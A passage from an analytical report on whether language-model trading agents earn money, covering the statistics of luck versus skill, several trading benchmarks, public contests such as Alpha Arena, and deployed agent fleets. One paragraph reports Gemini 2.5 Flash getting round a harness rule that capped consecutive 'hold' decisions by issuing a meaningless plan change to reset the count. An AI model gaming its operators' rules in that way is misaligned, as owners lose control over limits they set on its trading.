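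| Length of record | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 17 days of round-the-clock trading | 9.3 |
| 82 trading days | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 1.0 |
| 16 years | 0.5 |

Some public contests between models have lasted only 17 days. Even a strategy as good as Lopez-Lira and Tang's in its best period would probably not be distinguishable from luck in that time. Recording the account's value every minute instead of every day would not help, because the formula depends on the number of years. Making more independent bets helps if each has an edge, because that raises the Sharpe ratio.

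Bad luck can also hide skill. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has only an even chance of reaching t = 2 after four years, and needs about eight years for an 80% chance. This test measures only whether the agent outperformed cash. An index fund can pass it in a rising market, so a test of skill has to apply the formula to alpha.

The formula gives a standard error of about 1 for a Sharpe ratio measured over one year, so a 95% confidence interval should be about 3.9 wide. Wang found a median width of 3.9 across 26 simulated runs of about a year each. An agent with a measured Sharpe ratio of 1 could therefore have a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3.

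*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from a short test. In it, 13 models traded shares in 20 large US companies between March and June 2025. This was after most of the models' training cutoffs, so most could not have memorized the prices. Holding all 20 stocks returned 0.4%. Eight models did better, and the best returned 2.5% before trading costs.

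A lead of 2.1 percentage points over four months is small compared with the variation between runs. When Chen and colleagues ran one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, three times on the same data, its returns had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. It came last in a falling market in early 2025 and first in the rising market that followed. Every model trailed the simple portfolio in the falling market and beat it in the rising one, so a developer could have concluded that the models were better or worse than the portfolio by choosing the dates.

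### Picking the best of many strategies

Developers usually test more than one version of an agent. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts combined with three memory settings, which makes 12 versions. A developer who runs each version five times has 60 results to choose from.

A developer who tests many versions of a trading agent and publishes only the best can show a high Sharpe ratio even if none of them has any skill. In a one-year test, the best of 12 independent versions without skill would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, and the best of 60 about 2.3. In a four-month test, these figures rise to about 2.9 and 4.1.

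The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014, corrects for this. It starts with the Sharpe ratio that the luckiest of N versions would be expected to have if none had any skill:

$$S_N = s\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across versions, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The winner's Sharpe ratio S must exceed this hurdle by more than its margin of error. For returns that roughly follow a normal curve, the deflated ratio is

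$$\text{DSR} \approx \Phi\left((S - S_N)\sqrt{T}\right)$$

The result is a probability, despite the name. Suppose the best of 12 versions has a Sharpe ratio of 2 after one year, and the versions' ratios vary about as much as they would by luck alone. The confidence that the best version has any edge appears to be 98% without the correction, but falls to about 63% with a hurdle of 1.7. The full formula also adjusts for lopsided returns, such as small gains on most days and an occasional very large loss.

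A fair correction requires an honest count of everything the developer tried, including abandoned versions. It also requires judgement, because 12 similar prompts may produce nearly the same trades and count as only two or three independent attempts. Xu and colleagues found no study in their sample that had applied such a correction. FinMem's developers chose its risk setting because that setting had the highest return in the test period.

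Choosing which assets to test causes the same problem. CryptoTrade, another agent in the review, traded in simulated 2023 markets, but its developers justified their choice of coins by market value in June 2024. Wang's list of 56 large US companies has this weakness too. An equal investment in all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because the list consists of companies that are large today.

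### Ninety-one runs in three markets

Wang designed the rta-bench-1 benchmark to address both memory and luck. It covers the rising US market of 2026 up to 11 November, the long decline of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The agents started with $100,000 in simulated money and could hold up to ten of 56 stocks, without borrowing. After every fifth trading day they received prices, indicators and headlines that had already appeared. The benchmark then filled their orders at the next opening price and deducted realistic costs.

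Six models from four companies completed 91 runs, some with real names and dates and others with both hidden ("blind" runs). The table gives average returns in the blind runs.

| Trader | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
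| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |

The agents kept about half their money in cash, so they lost less than the market in 2022 and earned less when it rose. To separate skill from market exposure, Wang compared each run's daily returns with those of the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. These exposures accounted for 78% of the typical run's result. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the largest absolute t-statistic was 1.79. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

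A single run is weak evidence of which model is best. Two runs of the same model in the same period differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points when only the random seed changed, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

Wang also examined the 9,101 individual purchases and sales, which provide more evidence than 91 final balances. For each trade, the benchmark substituted a random share from the same industry on the same day and repeated this 1,000 times, an approach similar to Fama and French's simulation of unskilled funds. An agent without skill should rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the runs averaged 54. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile, but six ranked below the 5th. The shares the agents sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents would have done better to keep them.

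The agents' timing was poor in the 2020 crash. They had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked on 19 February and 14% when it reached its low on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they still had only 42% in shares. A self-funding agent that sold at the bottom like this would have had less capital left to earn its running costs during the recovery.

The trend-following rule, which buys shares when their recent average price rises above a longer-term average, beat every agent in 2026 and 2020. It needs no language model and costs almost nothing to run. However, it was the best of five simple rules in the test, and the other four did much worse, so part of its lead may be luck. It also benefited from a list of companies that went on to do well. In 2022 it did worse than five of the six models.

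The agents might still have been able to pay their bills. With $20,000, GPT-5.6 Luna's average return in 2026 would have produced $1,560 in just over ten months, more than the $1,000 annual cost used in earlier examples. The S&P 500 fund would have produced $2,420. In 2022, Luna would have lost $740 before costs.

### Whether reading the news helped

All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy shares with positive news, but the benchmark's news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with the next week's return relative to the market. News should be a language model's main advantage over a simple rule, because language models are best at reading.

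Wang then reran two of the models without headlines, and again with each company's headlines attached to a different company. If the agents had profited from the news, both changes should have lowered their returns. Returns were 0.3 percentage points lower on average without headlines, with a margin of error of about three points, and 2.2 points lower with the wrong headlines, which was also within the margin of error. In StockBench, the return of one model, Kimi K2, fell from 1.9% to 1.4% without news. This is only weak evidence that news helped, because a half-point difference over four months could easily be luck.

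The agents picked out the right kind of news. They bought shares with good earnings or outlook news 1.5 to 2.8 times as often as shares with other good news. But by the time their orders went through, most of the price change had already happened.

GPT-5.6 Luna's headline ratings did slightly better than the benchmark's word-based score. The ratings had a small but statistically significant correlation of 0.021 with the next day's return. A strategy based on them would have replaced 82% of its top-ranked shares every day, and trading costs of 2.7 basis points per purchase or sale would have wiped out the profit.

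Owners' instructions had a clearer effect. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash whenever the market looked uncertain, its holdings of shares fell by an average of 30 percentage points. No rule in that experiment made it choose better shares. Three models that were allowed to borrow never did, unlike the models in Elm Wealth's game, which bet far too much. How much risk a model takes therefore seems to depend heavily on how the task is set up.

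### Ten models in the Chinese market

The models in rta-bench-1 were mostly small or mid-size. Zhu and colleagues tested larger ones in KTD-Fin, a benchmark covering 300 large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026. The agents saw masked price data but no news, and could use tools to search for promising shares. The index of those companies returned 36.9%, and five of the ten models beat it.

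Zhu and colleagues then split the returns into three parts. The market part came from holding shares, and the style part from favouring certain types, such as volatile ones or recent winners. The rest came from choosing particular shares. In the table, the total is for each model's middle run while the parts are averages over its runs, so the parts do not add up exactly to the total. Turnover is how often the agent replaced its portfolio in a year.

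| Model | Total return | Market | Style | Share selection | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 14 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 32 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 | 44 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 | 25 |
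| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.3% | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | 85 |

Nine of the ten models lost money through their choice of shares, and Claude Opus 4.7 roughly broke even. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest total return but ranked sixth at choosing shares. The four models that chose shares worst also traded the most. Buying cost 0.05% and selling 0.15%, so replacing a portfolio 100 times a year would cost between 10 and 20% of its value, depending on how turnover is counted. These costs probably explain part of the losses.

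All ten agents gained from favouring certain types of share, but these style returns are harder to interpret. Knowing which types will do well would be a valuable skill, but the agents all made similar choices in a single period, so the result could easily reverse in a different market, as it did for many of the fund managers in S&P's records.

Zhu and colleagues trained 18 conventional machine-learning models on price data up to 2022 and ran them on the same market. Several matched the best language models' returns with much less risk. The best returned 86.6% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02, while no language model had a Sharpe ratio above 1.15. The best of 18 models probably had some luck, but others also did well, including the standard method LightGBM, which returned 66.2% with a Sharpe ratio of 1.29. An agent might therefore do better to train such a model than to choose the shares itself.

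### What these tests could have missed

A benchmark like Wang's could miss a useful edge. The typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of about 14% would have been statistically significant. An agent with $20,000 and a true alpha of 5% would earn an extra $1,000 a year, but its expected t-statistic would be about 0.7 after one year and would take more than eight years to reach 2. The average over all 91 runs is much more precise and makes a positive alpha for the whole group unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one good model among several bad ones.

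Neither benchmark includes crypto or the strongest models of late 2026. Wang's agents made only one model call per decision, without tools or long-term memory, and traded at most once a week. They chose among some of the world's most closely watched companies, where Lopez-Lira and Tang's results suggest that reading the news helps least.

Wang's data contain one hint of an edge for a faster agent. Hourly prices were available for 225 earnings or outlook announcements made outside regular trading hours in 2026. A trader who acted about an hour after each headline and held until the next day's close would have beaten the market by an average of 0.55% per trade after costs. With $1,000 in each trade, the total gain over the market would have been about $1,240, enough to run a cheap agent. The t-statistic was 1.97, but Wang examined many combinations of news and timing, so the result may be due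 to chance. Few people trade at those hours, so the recorded prices may not have been available to a real buyer. The agent would also need a live news feed, a brokerage account and a way to hedge against moves in the whole market.

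## Public contests between language models at live prices

Since 2025, several companies and universities have tested language models at live prices, often in public and against each other, because those prices cannot have been in the models' training data. Some contests use real money, while others use paper trading, in which agents trade with simulated money. Most last between two and ten weeks, which is too short to distinguish skill from luck, but they show how the models manage an account without human intervention.

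### Alpha Arena's first season

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. On 18 October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin, ether and dogecoin. The models traded on Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange, so outsiders could check every trade. The season ended on 3 November.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a harness that sent each model recent prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account every two to three minutes, but no news. The model could bet on a rise, bet on a fall, hold or close a position. When it opened a position, it also had to choose the size, the leverage and the prices at which to take its profit or cut its loss. It could not see its past decisions or add to an existing position.

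One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trades shows how much risk this allowed. On 19 October, with an account worth $10,259, it bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000. It planned to sell at $111,000 for a profit of about $1,840, or at $106,361 for a loss of about $1,030. A 3.8% fall would have taken bitcoin to the exchange's liquidation price. The harness prompted Claude 443 times over the next 16 hours, and Claude held every time until bitcoin reached the target. The account was up 23% shortly before the sale and down 31% two weeks later.

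Only two of the six models finished with a profit.

| Model | Final balance | Return | Balance in the founder's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | 22.3% | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | 4.9% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | −30.8% | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | −45.3% | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | −56.7% | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | −62.7% | $4,126 |

The first column is calculated from the gains and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. The last column comes from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which took its figures from a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and noted that the contest's own website showed different figures. The first column is probably right, because Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* cites the organisers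 for a GPT-5 loss of more than 62%, which fits only that column. On either set of figures, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their money in 17 days.

Gemini made 238 trades and Claude 38, according to Protos. Qwen made only 43 trades but paid the most in fees ($1,654, compared with Gemini's $1,331) because fees depend on position size and Qwen's positions were very large. Qwen paid about $38 in fees per trade, while Gemini paid less than $6. Without fees, Qwen, the winner, would have made about $3,900, so fees took more than two-fifths of its gross profit. Gemini would still have lost about $4,300 without fees.

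In Nof1's trial runs before the contest, fees determined most of the results because the models kept taking profits smaller than the cost of the trade. Nof1 responded by encouraging fewer, larger positions and introducing leverage. Trading less often saves money, but leverage raises the fee in proportion to the position, so the price has to move just as far to cover it.

The balances also leave out the cost of running the models. One prompt every two and a half minutes is about 9,800 model calls over the season. At the prices DX Research Group paid per decision, those calls would cost about $200 with the cheaper model and $4,800 with the more expensive one. Qwen's $2,232 profit would have covered the cheaper model's bill but less than half of the more expensive one's.

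### Luck in the first season

On 27 October, nine days into the contest, Qwen and DeepSeek had both roughly doubled their money. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* shows that after the market turned, DeepSeek was still in first place on 31 October, with $14,764 to Qwen's $13,121. Three days later, DeepSeek was almost back where it had started and Qwen had won. DeepSeek would have won if the contest had closed on 31 October, and a close on 27 October might have made the contest famous as proof that language models can double an account in nine days.

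Magnus Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, checked how surprising the gains at the peak were. He simulated a trader that bought and sold the same six assets at random, with similar leverage and about as often as the models. In about 10% of cases the random trader did as well as the contest's leader had done by then. That is already above the 5% that researchers usually accept as a threshold for ruling out luck. It also matters that there were six contestants. If each of six independent random traders has a 10% chance of such a gain, the chance that at least one of them achieves it is

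$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

Ross conceded that such a test was unnecessary for the final results, because most of the models had lost heavily by then. His random traders' accounts rose and fell in much the same way as the models'.

The models' win rates also look like the result of chance. All six made money on 25 to 30% of their trades, but a win rate depends on where a trader places its exits. During its bitcoin trade, Claude also held the token XRP, with a profit target 15% above the purchase price and a stop 5% below it. If the price moves at random, the chance that it reaches the target first is about 5/(5 + 15), or 25%, and one win of 15% makes up for three losses of 5%. The same calculation gives 36% for the bitcoin trade. A trader who picked positions at random and used exits like these would therefore have had a win rate not far from the models' and would have broken even before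 costs.

Nof1 had warned during the season that early successes might be luck, and it thought the models' habits were more informative than their ranking. Claude rarely bet that prices would fall, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. Qwen took the largest positions and reported the most confidence in its trades, while GPT-5 reported the least. Confidence seemed unrelated to performance. These habits matter to an owner because they can decide the result. A model that nearly always bets on rising prices will look skilled in any rising market.

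Nof1 also found that details of the prompt easily confused the models. Early versions listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the reverse order, mistaking a rise for a fall, even when a note explained the order. Another version of the harness temporarily allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash complained about the rule in its private reasoning, issued a meaningless change of plan to reset the count, and went back to holding. No money was at stake here, but a limit on position size is also a harness rule, and an owner would want to know whether the model will look for a way around it.

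### Four sets of rules in Season 1.5

Nof1 ran a second round, called Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that follow the Nasdaq index and the share prices of large US technology companies such as Nvidia and Tesla. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a review of both seasons, points out that these tokens differ from ordinary shares in liquidity and settlement rules.

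Each of the eight models traded under four sets of rules, with a separate $10,000 of real money for each set, so Nof1 put up $320,000 in total. The first set was a baseline, the second enforced strict limits on losses, the third showed each model its rivals' balances and ranks, and the fourth lifted the cap on leverage.

The models lost about a third of the money, or more than $100,000, in two weeks. Only six of the 32 accounts finished with a profit. The best was a Grok 4.20 account, which gained 34.6% under rules that let it see the competition. Grok's four accounts averaged a 12.1% return, so the other three must have averaged about 4.6%. The four-account average is good for a contest where most accounts lost money, and it is somewhat better evidence of skill than a single winning account. But Grok was the best of eight models, and its four accounts traded the same few assets over the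 same two weeks.

Trading costs mattered again. Grok made 158 trades in its best account, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same rules. If Qwen had put $10,000 into each trade and paid the 0.09% that Naja and colleagues' crypto agents paid to open and close a position, its fees would have totaled about $12,800, more than the account held at the start. In the first season, Qwen had made only 43 trades in 17 days. Because it traded so differently in the two contests, its earlier win is weak evidence of how it would handle another market.

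Alpha Arena's Season 2 had not begun as of 27 November 2026, according to Sina, so the contest has produced no new results for almost a year. Nof1 raised $15 million in May 2026 and now plans to test its own models, with web search, more time to reason and several steps per decision. It also plans longer runs and a comparison with simple strategies such as buying and holding, which both seasons so far lacked.

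### Contests with simulated money

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models simulated accounts for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. They received news headlines and a memory of recent days, unlike the models in Alpha Arena's first season. Each model ran one portfolio of 15 large US stocks and funds, without leverage or bets on falling prices, and another of contracts on ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket, such as whether the US would enter a recession in 2025.

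All 21 models made money trading shares, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%. The simplest explanation is that the market was rising, since none of the models could bet on a fall. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money. The median model lost 22%, and five lost more than 40%. The simulation deducted no trading costs and assumed that the models' orders did not move prices, so real accounts would probably have done worse.

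To test whether the models were merely guessing, Yu and colleagues also recalculated each model's returns as if it had made every decision several days late. If its choices were random, a delay should make no difference on average. On Polymarket, delays of four days or more lowered returns by about two percentage points, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents were responding to real information. However, the effect is small beside a median loss of 22%, and all 21 models traded the same ten questions, so one or two events could have produced it. In shares, a two-day delay slightly improved the average return, and the longest delay, 16 days, lowered it by only 0.2 points. If an agent's stock picks are about as good 16 days later, there is little reason to pay for daily decisions.

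HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a more recent trial, in which ten models each started with $100,000 in April 2026 and traded major currency pairs, precious metals and a US share index for six weeks. The school says the market data was live but not whether the capital was real. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1%. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and roughly broke even. DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, and two of those three were among the biggest losers. In one place the school credits Kimi K2.5 with the strongest return, which is inconsistent with the rest of its account, so its finer rankings deserve some caution.

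### A model that beat the index by ten points

The most impressive result in these contests comes from *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026). The agents started with $10,000 of simulated money on 19 November 2025 and could trade US shares and funds every hour. They could search the web, query a financial database and read their own trading history. By 9 January 2026, DeepSeek-V3 had gained 14.2%, compared with 4.3% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%.

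With real money, DeepSeek's $1,420 profit over seven weeks would have covered the $1,000 annual running cost used in earlier examples, as a self-funding agent's profit would need to. Hourly decisions during market hours would have cost about $5 over that period at DX Research Group's price for a cheap model, plus the cost of any web searches. If the agent kept to ordinary shares and funds, it also gained its lead without leverage.

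Seven weeks is a very short time, however. A portfolio of a few volatile shares can easily have returns that differ from the index with a volatility of 25% a year. Over seven weeks, luck alone would then typically put it about nine points ahead or behind:

$$25\% \times \sqrt{7/52} \approx 9\%$$

DeepSeek, the best of several models, beat the index by about ten points. Jiang and colleagues also compared the agents with two funds run by well-known investors, Bill Miller and Cathie Wood, which gained about 10% and 8%. Both funds also beat the index by several points, so the period may have favoured certain kinds of shares, and some of DeepSeek's lead could have come from holding them.

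Jiang and colleagues explain the gap between the models differently. They examined four market events and concluded that GPT-5 and Claude repeated the consensus view, sold during a brief shock and missed the recovery, while DeepSeek bought when prices were low. This describes what happened but does not establish that DeepSeek had better judgement, because someone looking back at any set of accounts can find that the winner bought low.

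A better test is whether DeepSeek's models do well elsewhere. The table compares the contests so far.

| Contest | Money | Length | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 (crypto) | Real | 17 days | Qwen3 Max, 22.3% | Four of six models lost 31–63% |
| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 (technology stock tokens) | Real | Two weeks | Grok 4.20, 34.6% in one account | About a third of all capital lost |
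| LiveTradeBench (US shares) | Simulated | 50 trading days | GPT-4.1, 6.3% | Median gain of 3.6% |
| LiveTradeBench (Polymarket) | Simulated | 50 trading days | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 20.5% | Median loss of 22.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues (US shares) | Simulated | Seven weeks | DeepSeek-V3, 14.2% | S&P 500 fund gained 4.3% |
| HKU Business School (mainly currencies) | Not specified | Six weeks | Qwen3.5 Plus, 9.9% | DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1% |

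DeepSeek's models came first in one contest, second in another and last in a third, though these were different versions. A single version of GPT-5 also ranked differently in two tests that overlapped by a week, coming third of 21 in LiveTradeBench's share portfolios and last of six in Alpha Arena's first season. Across LiveTradeBench's two markets, the correlation between the models' Sharpe ratios was close to zero. If some models were much better traders than others, their rankings should be more consistent.

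Season 1.5 took place within the seven weeks in which the S&P 500 fund gained 4.3%, so a long slump in US shares cannot explain why its models lost a third of their money. Leverage and frequent trading are more likely causes.

### The count across eleven arenas

Jim Moran compared 11 such contests on his blog, Flat Circle. According to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor, at least one model was profitable in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two. Sina describes all 11 as real-money contests.

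The presence of at least one profitable model in every contest is weak evidence that models can trade profitably. If each model had only a 25% chance of a profit, a contest with eight independent models would still produce at least one profitable model 90% of the time. The medians are more informative. If the median model were as likely to gain as to lose, it would be profitable in two or fewer of 11 contests only about 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the contests were independent, but some ran at the same time and in the same markets. The count still supports the conclusion that a typical model in a typical contest loses money.

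The contests are worth considering even though they are short. One lucky trade can decide the ranking, so a short contest is poor evidence about which model is best, but it is better evidence about the models as a group, especially when many accounts lose far more than the market did. Fees and leverage are a plausible cause of the losses, and they would keep reducing the balances in a longer contest.

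### Why accurate forecasts need not beat a price

Most of the language models in LiveTradeBench lost money on Polymarket, although prediction markets ought to suit them. The questions in these markets are about news and politics, and a model can answer them without reading charts. The models mentioned news in 98% of their explanations for Polymarket decisions. The models that bet on football in KellyBench also lost money.

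A forecaster can be accurate and still make no profit from trading. Suppose an agent predicts that none of 100 unlikely events will happen and is right about 95 of them. For each event, it buys a contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. If the market already prices these contracts at 95 cents, the agent gains 5 cents on each of 95 contracts and loses 95 cents on each of the other five, for a total profit of zero. An agent that copied the market's prices would likewise score well in a forecasting tournament but have no trading edge.

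To make money, an agent has to disagree with the price and be right to do so. Suppose the true probability of an event is p*, the market price is q and the agent's forecast is p. Both q and p are estimates of p* with random errors, whose typical sizes are σ_q and σ_p. If the errors are independent, and nothing else is known about the event, the best estimate of the true probability lies between the two:

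$$\mathbb{E}[p^* \mid p, q] = q + w(p - q), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_p^2}$$

The weight w is the share of the disagreement that the agent can expect to be real. If the market is typically wrong by 2 percentage points and the agent by 6, w is 2²/(2² + 6²), or 10%. If the agent estimates an event's probability at 40% and the market price implies 30%, the best estimate is therefore 31%. The agent expects to make 10 cents on a contract that costs 30 cents, but its true expected profit is 1 cent, which a spread of a cent or two would eliminate.

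Under the formula, an agent can have some edge before costs without being more accurate than the market, as long as its errors are independent of the market's. But a language model reads much of the same news as other traders, so it will often share their mistakes. If its forecast is the market's view with some noise added, w is zero, and every disagreement with the market is the agent's own error.

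Bet sizing makes the problem worse. If an agent using the Kelly formula estimates its edge at 10 cents when the true edge is 1 cent, it will stake ten times the correct Kelly amount. Staking more than about twice the correct amount shrinks an account in the long run. This may help explain how models could lose more than half their money on Polymarket without leverage. The remedy is to move each forecast most of the way towards the market price before betting, which leaves far fewer bets worth making.

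It also takes many bets to find out whether a forecaster has an edge. Polymarket let people bet on which model would finish last in Alpha Arena, and on 31 October the price implied a 1% chance that it would be Grok. Ross's statistical model put the chance at about 9%, so he staked $1 for a possible payout of $100, and lost. If his model was right, the bet had an average payout of about $9, but he would still have lost it about 91% of the time.

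### Bare harnesses and older models

Azhang attributes the first season's losses to Nof1 making the task hard on purpose. The models received only columns of numbers, which they handle badly, and had few assets and actions to choose from. They also had no record of their earlier decisions, so they could not learn from mistakes. A better harness would probably have prevented some of the losses, since a simple cap on leverage would have stopped positions like Claude's $67,000 of bitcoin.

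But the other contests removed several of these handicaps. LiveTradeBench's agents had news and memory, and Jiang and colleagues gave theirs web search and their full trading history. Neither contest produced large losses in shares, yet most models with available results still failed to show an edge over the market. A richer harness seems to help a model more in avoiding large losses than in finding profitable trades. A self-funding agent would also have to pay for that harness.

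A stronger objection is that the contests tested older models. Alpha Arena's two seasons used models from 2025, and the newest models in the Hong Kong trial, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were from early 2026. None of these contests included a frontier model from late 2026, so they cannot show how well the current best models trade. Doug Clinton, who runs Intelligent Alpha, told Bloomberg that models tend to get better at predicting company earnings with every release.

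It is unclear whether such progress carries over to trading. Yu and colleagues compared each model's returns with its score on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was 0.05 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket. Jiang and colleagues and the Hong Kong school also found that the models with the best scores on general tests were not the best traders. These results are only weak evidence that more capable models are no better at trading. With 21 models, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is above about 0.43 or below about −0.43. Returns over a few weeks are also mostly luck, which would hide any moderate advantage that better models had.

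All the models in that comparison were also available at the same time, so the results provide little evidence about how a far more capable future model would perform. For example, a model that can write and test its own trading software over several days would be doing a different job from one that answers a prompt every three minutes. But professional traders would have the new model too.

### Whether anyone would announce a working strategy

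Izydorczyk, the former Coatue data scientist, expects whoever finds a profitable method to keep quiet about it, because trading on it would pay better than gaining followers.

A small calculation shows how little the lack of public success stories then proves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that consistently profitable agents exist, and an 80% chance that their owners would have kept them all secret if they did. Hearing of no such agent should then lower the 10% only to about 8%:

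$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9} \approx 8\%$$

The absence of public boasts about profits is therefore almost worthless as evidence. The contests provide a different kind of evidence, because their organisers chose the models and published the accounts during trading, so they could not hide the winners or the losers. Secrecy can explain why nobody entered a better strategy, but not why six models lost more than a quarter of their money. The results therefore apply to widely available models with fairly simple instructions, not to a secret system inside a trading firm.

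A newly launched self-funding agent would be much closer to the models in the contests. It would run on a model that anyone can rent, and it would have to find its own strategy unless its owner supplied a private one. A hedge fund can protect a method with contracts and locked computers, but an agent cannot stop the model it runs on from producing the same idea for another user.

Secrecy is also harder to keep on a blockchain. Trades on exchanges like Hyperliquid are public, so anyone can find a wallet that keeps making money and try to copy its trades, though they may not be able to tell whether a person, an ordinary program or a language model controls the wallet.

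## What deployed trading agents and their owners earned

The public contests covered a few dozen accounts, and the organisers wrote the agents' instructions. Far more agents trade for customers, who choose the settings and often put up the money. In September 2026, the lab DX Research Group published a record of two fleets of these agents. The record covered thousands of accounts, so the lab could trace losses to particular habits as well as count the winners.

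### Three weeks in a memecoin market

For 21 days in February and March 2026, the lab ran DX Terminal Pro, a trading tournament on the Base blockchain. Customers opened 3,505 vaults and funded them with real ether, and a separate agent traded each vault. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model and chose among 12 memecoins. About every five minutes, each agent decided whether to buy, sell or wait. Owners could write instructions and set five sliders for preferences such as risk and how often to trade.

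Barton and colleagues report that only 16.2% of the vaults made a profit and that the median vault ended with 0.49 of its deposit. Each swap cost 2.3%, a rate the lab had deliberately set high. If an agent swaps its whole balance 30 times while prices stand still, the fee alone reduces the balance to

$$0.977^{30} \approx 50\%$$

of what it was. The vaults averaged about 86 transactions each, though many of these probably used only part of the balance. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents in cheaper markets.

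Owners as a group deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92%, a much smaller loss than the median suggests. This could be because large vaults lost less than small ones, or because a few winners gained much of what the others lost. Some owners may also have withdrawn ether that their agents never traded. Fees came to about $460,000 on roughly $20 million of trades, and about $400,000 of that went to the protocol rather than to the people who supplied the pools.

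The agents often sold at the same time. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes. During one of these episodes, agents sold a single token 438 times, typically less than ten seconds apart. Each sale lowered the price, so the last agents to sell got the least. On average, two vaults had 30% of their tokens in common early in the tournament and 47% by the end.

Owners who used only the sliders and buttons and never chatted with their agent were the most successful, with 41% making a profit. But there were only 87 of them, and they may have differed from other owners in ways that mattered more, such as trading less.

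### The fleet on Hyperliquid

In June 2026 the lab started a second fleet, which traded about 100 perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, the exchange that hosted Alpha Arena. By mid-August customers had created between 500 and 599 agents, depending on how one counts, and about 100 were active at a time. Most agents had $10,000 in simulated money and traded at live prices, but a few customers used real money.

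Between 8 June and 26 July the fleet lost $217,000, or roughly $400 for each agent. It would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Among the households that Barber and Odean studied, by contrast, heavy traders did about as well as others before costs. The model calls probably cost less than $5,000, so most of the losses came from the trades themselves.

The lab also compared its agents with people who trade on Hyperliquid. The figures below cover four days in August, except the share of profitable accounts, which covers a week.

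| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made a profit | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per completed trade | −0.094% | 0.002% |
| Accounts with a profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Share of new positions that bet on a rise | About 78% | About 60% |
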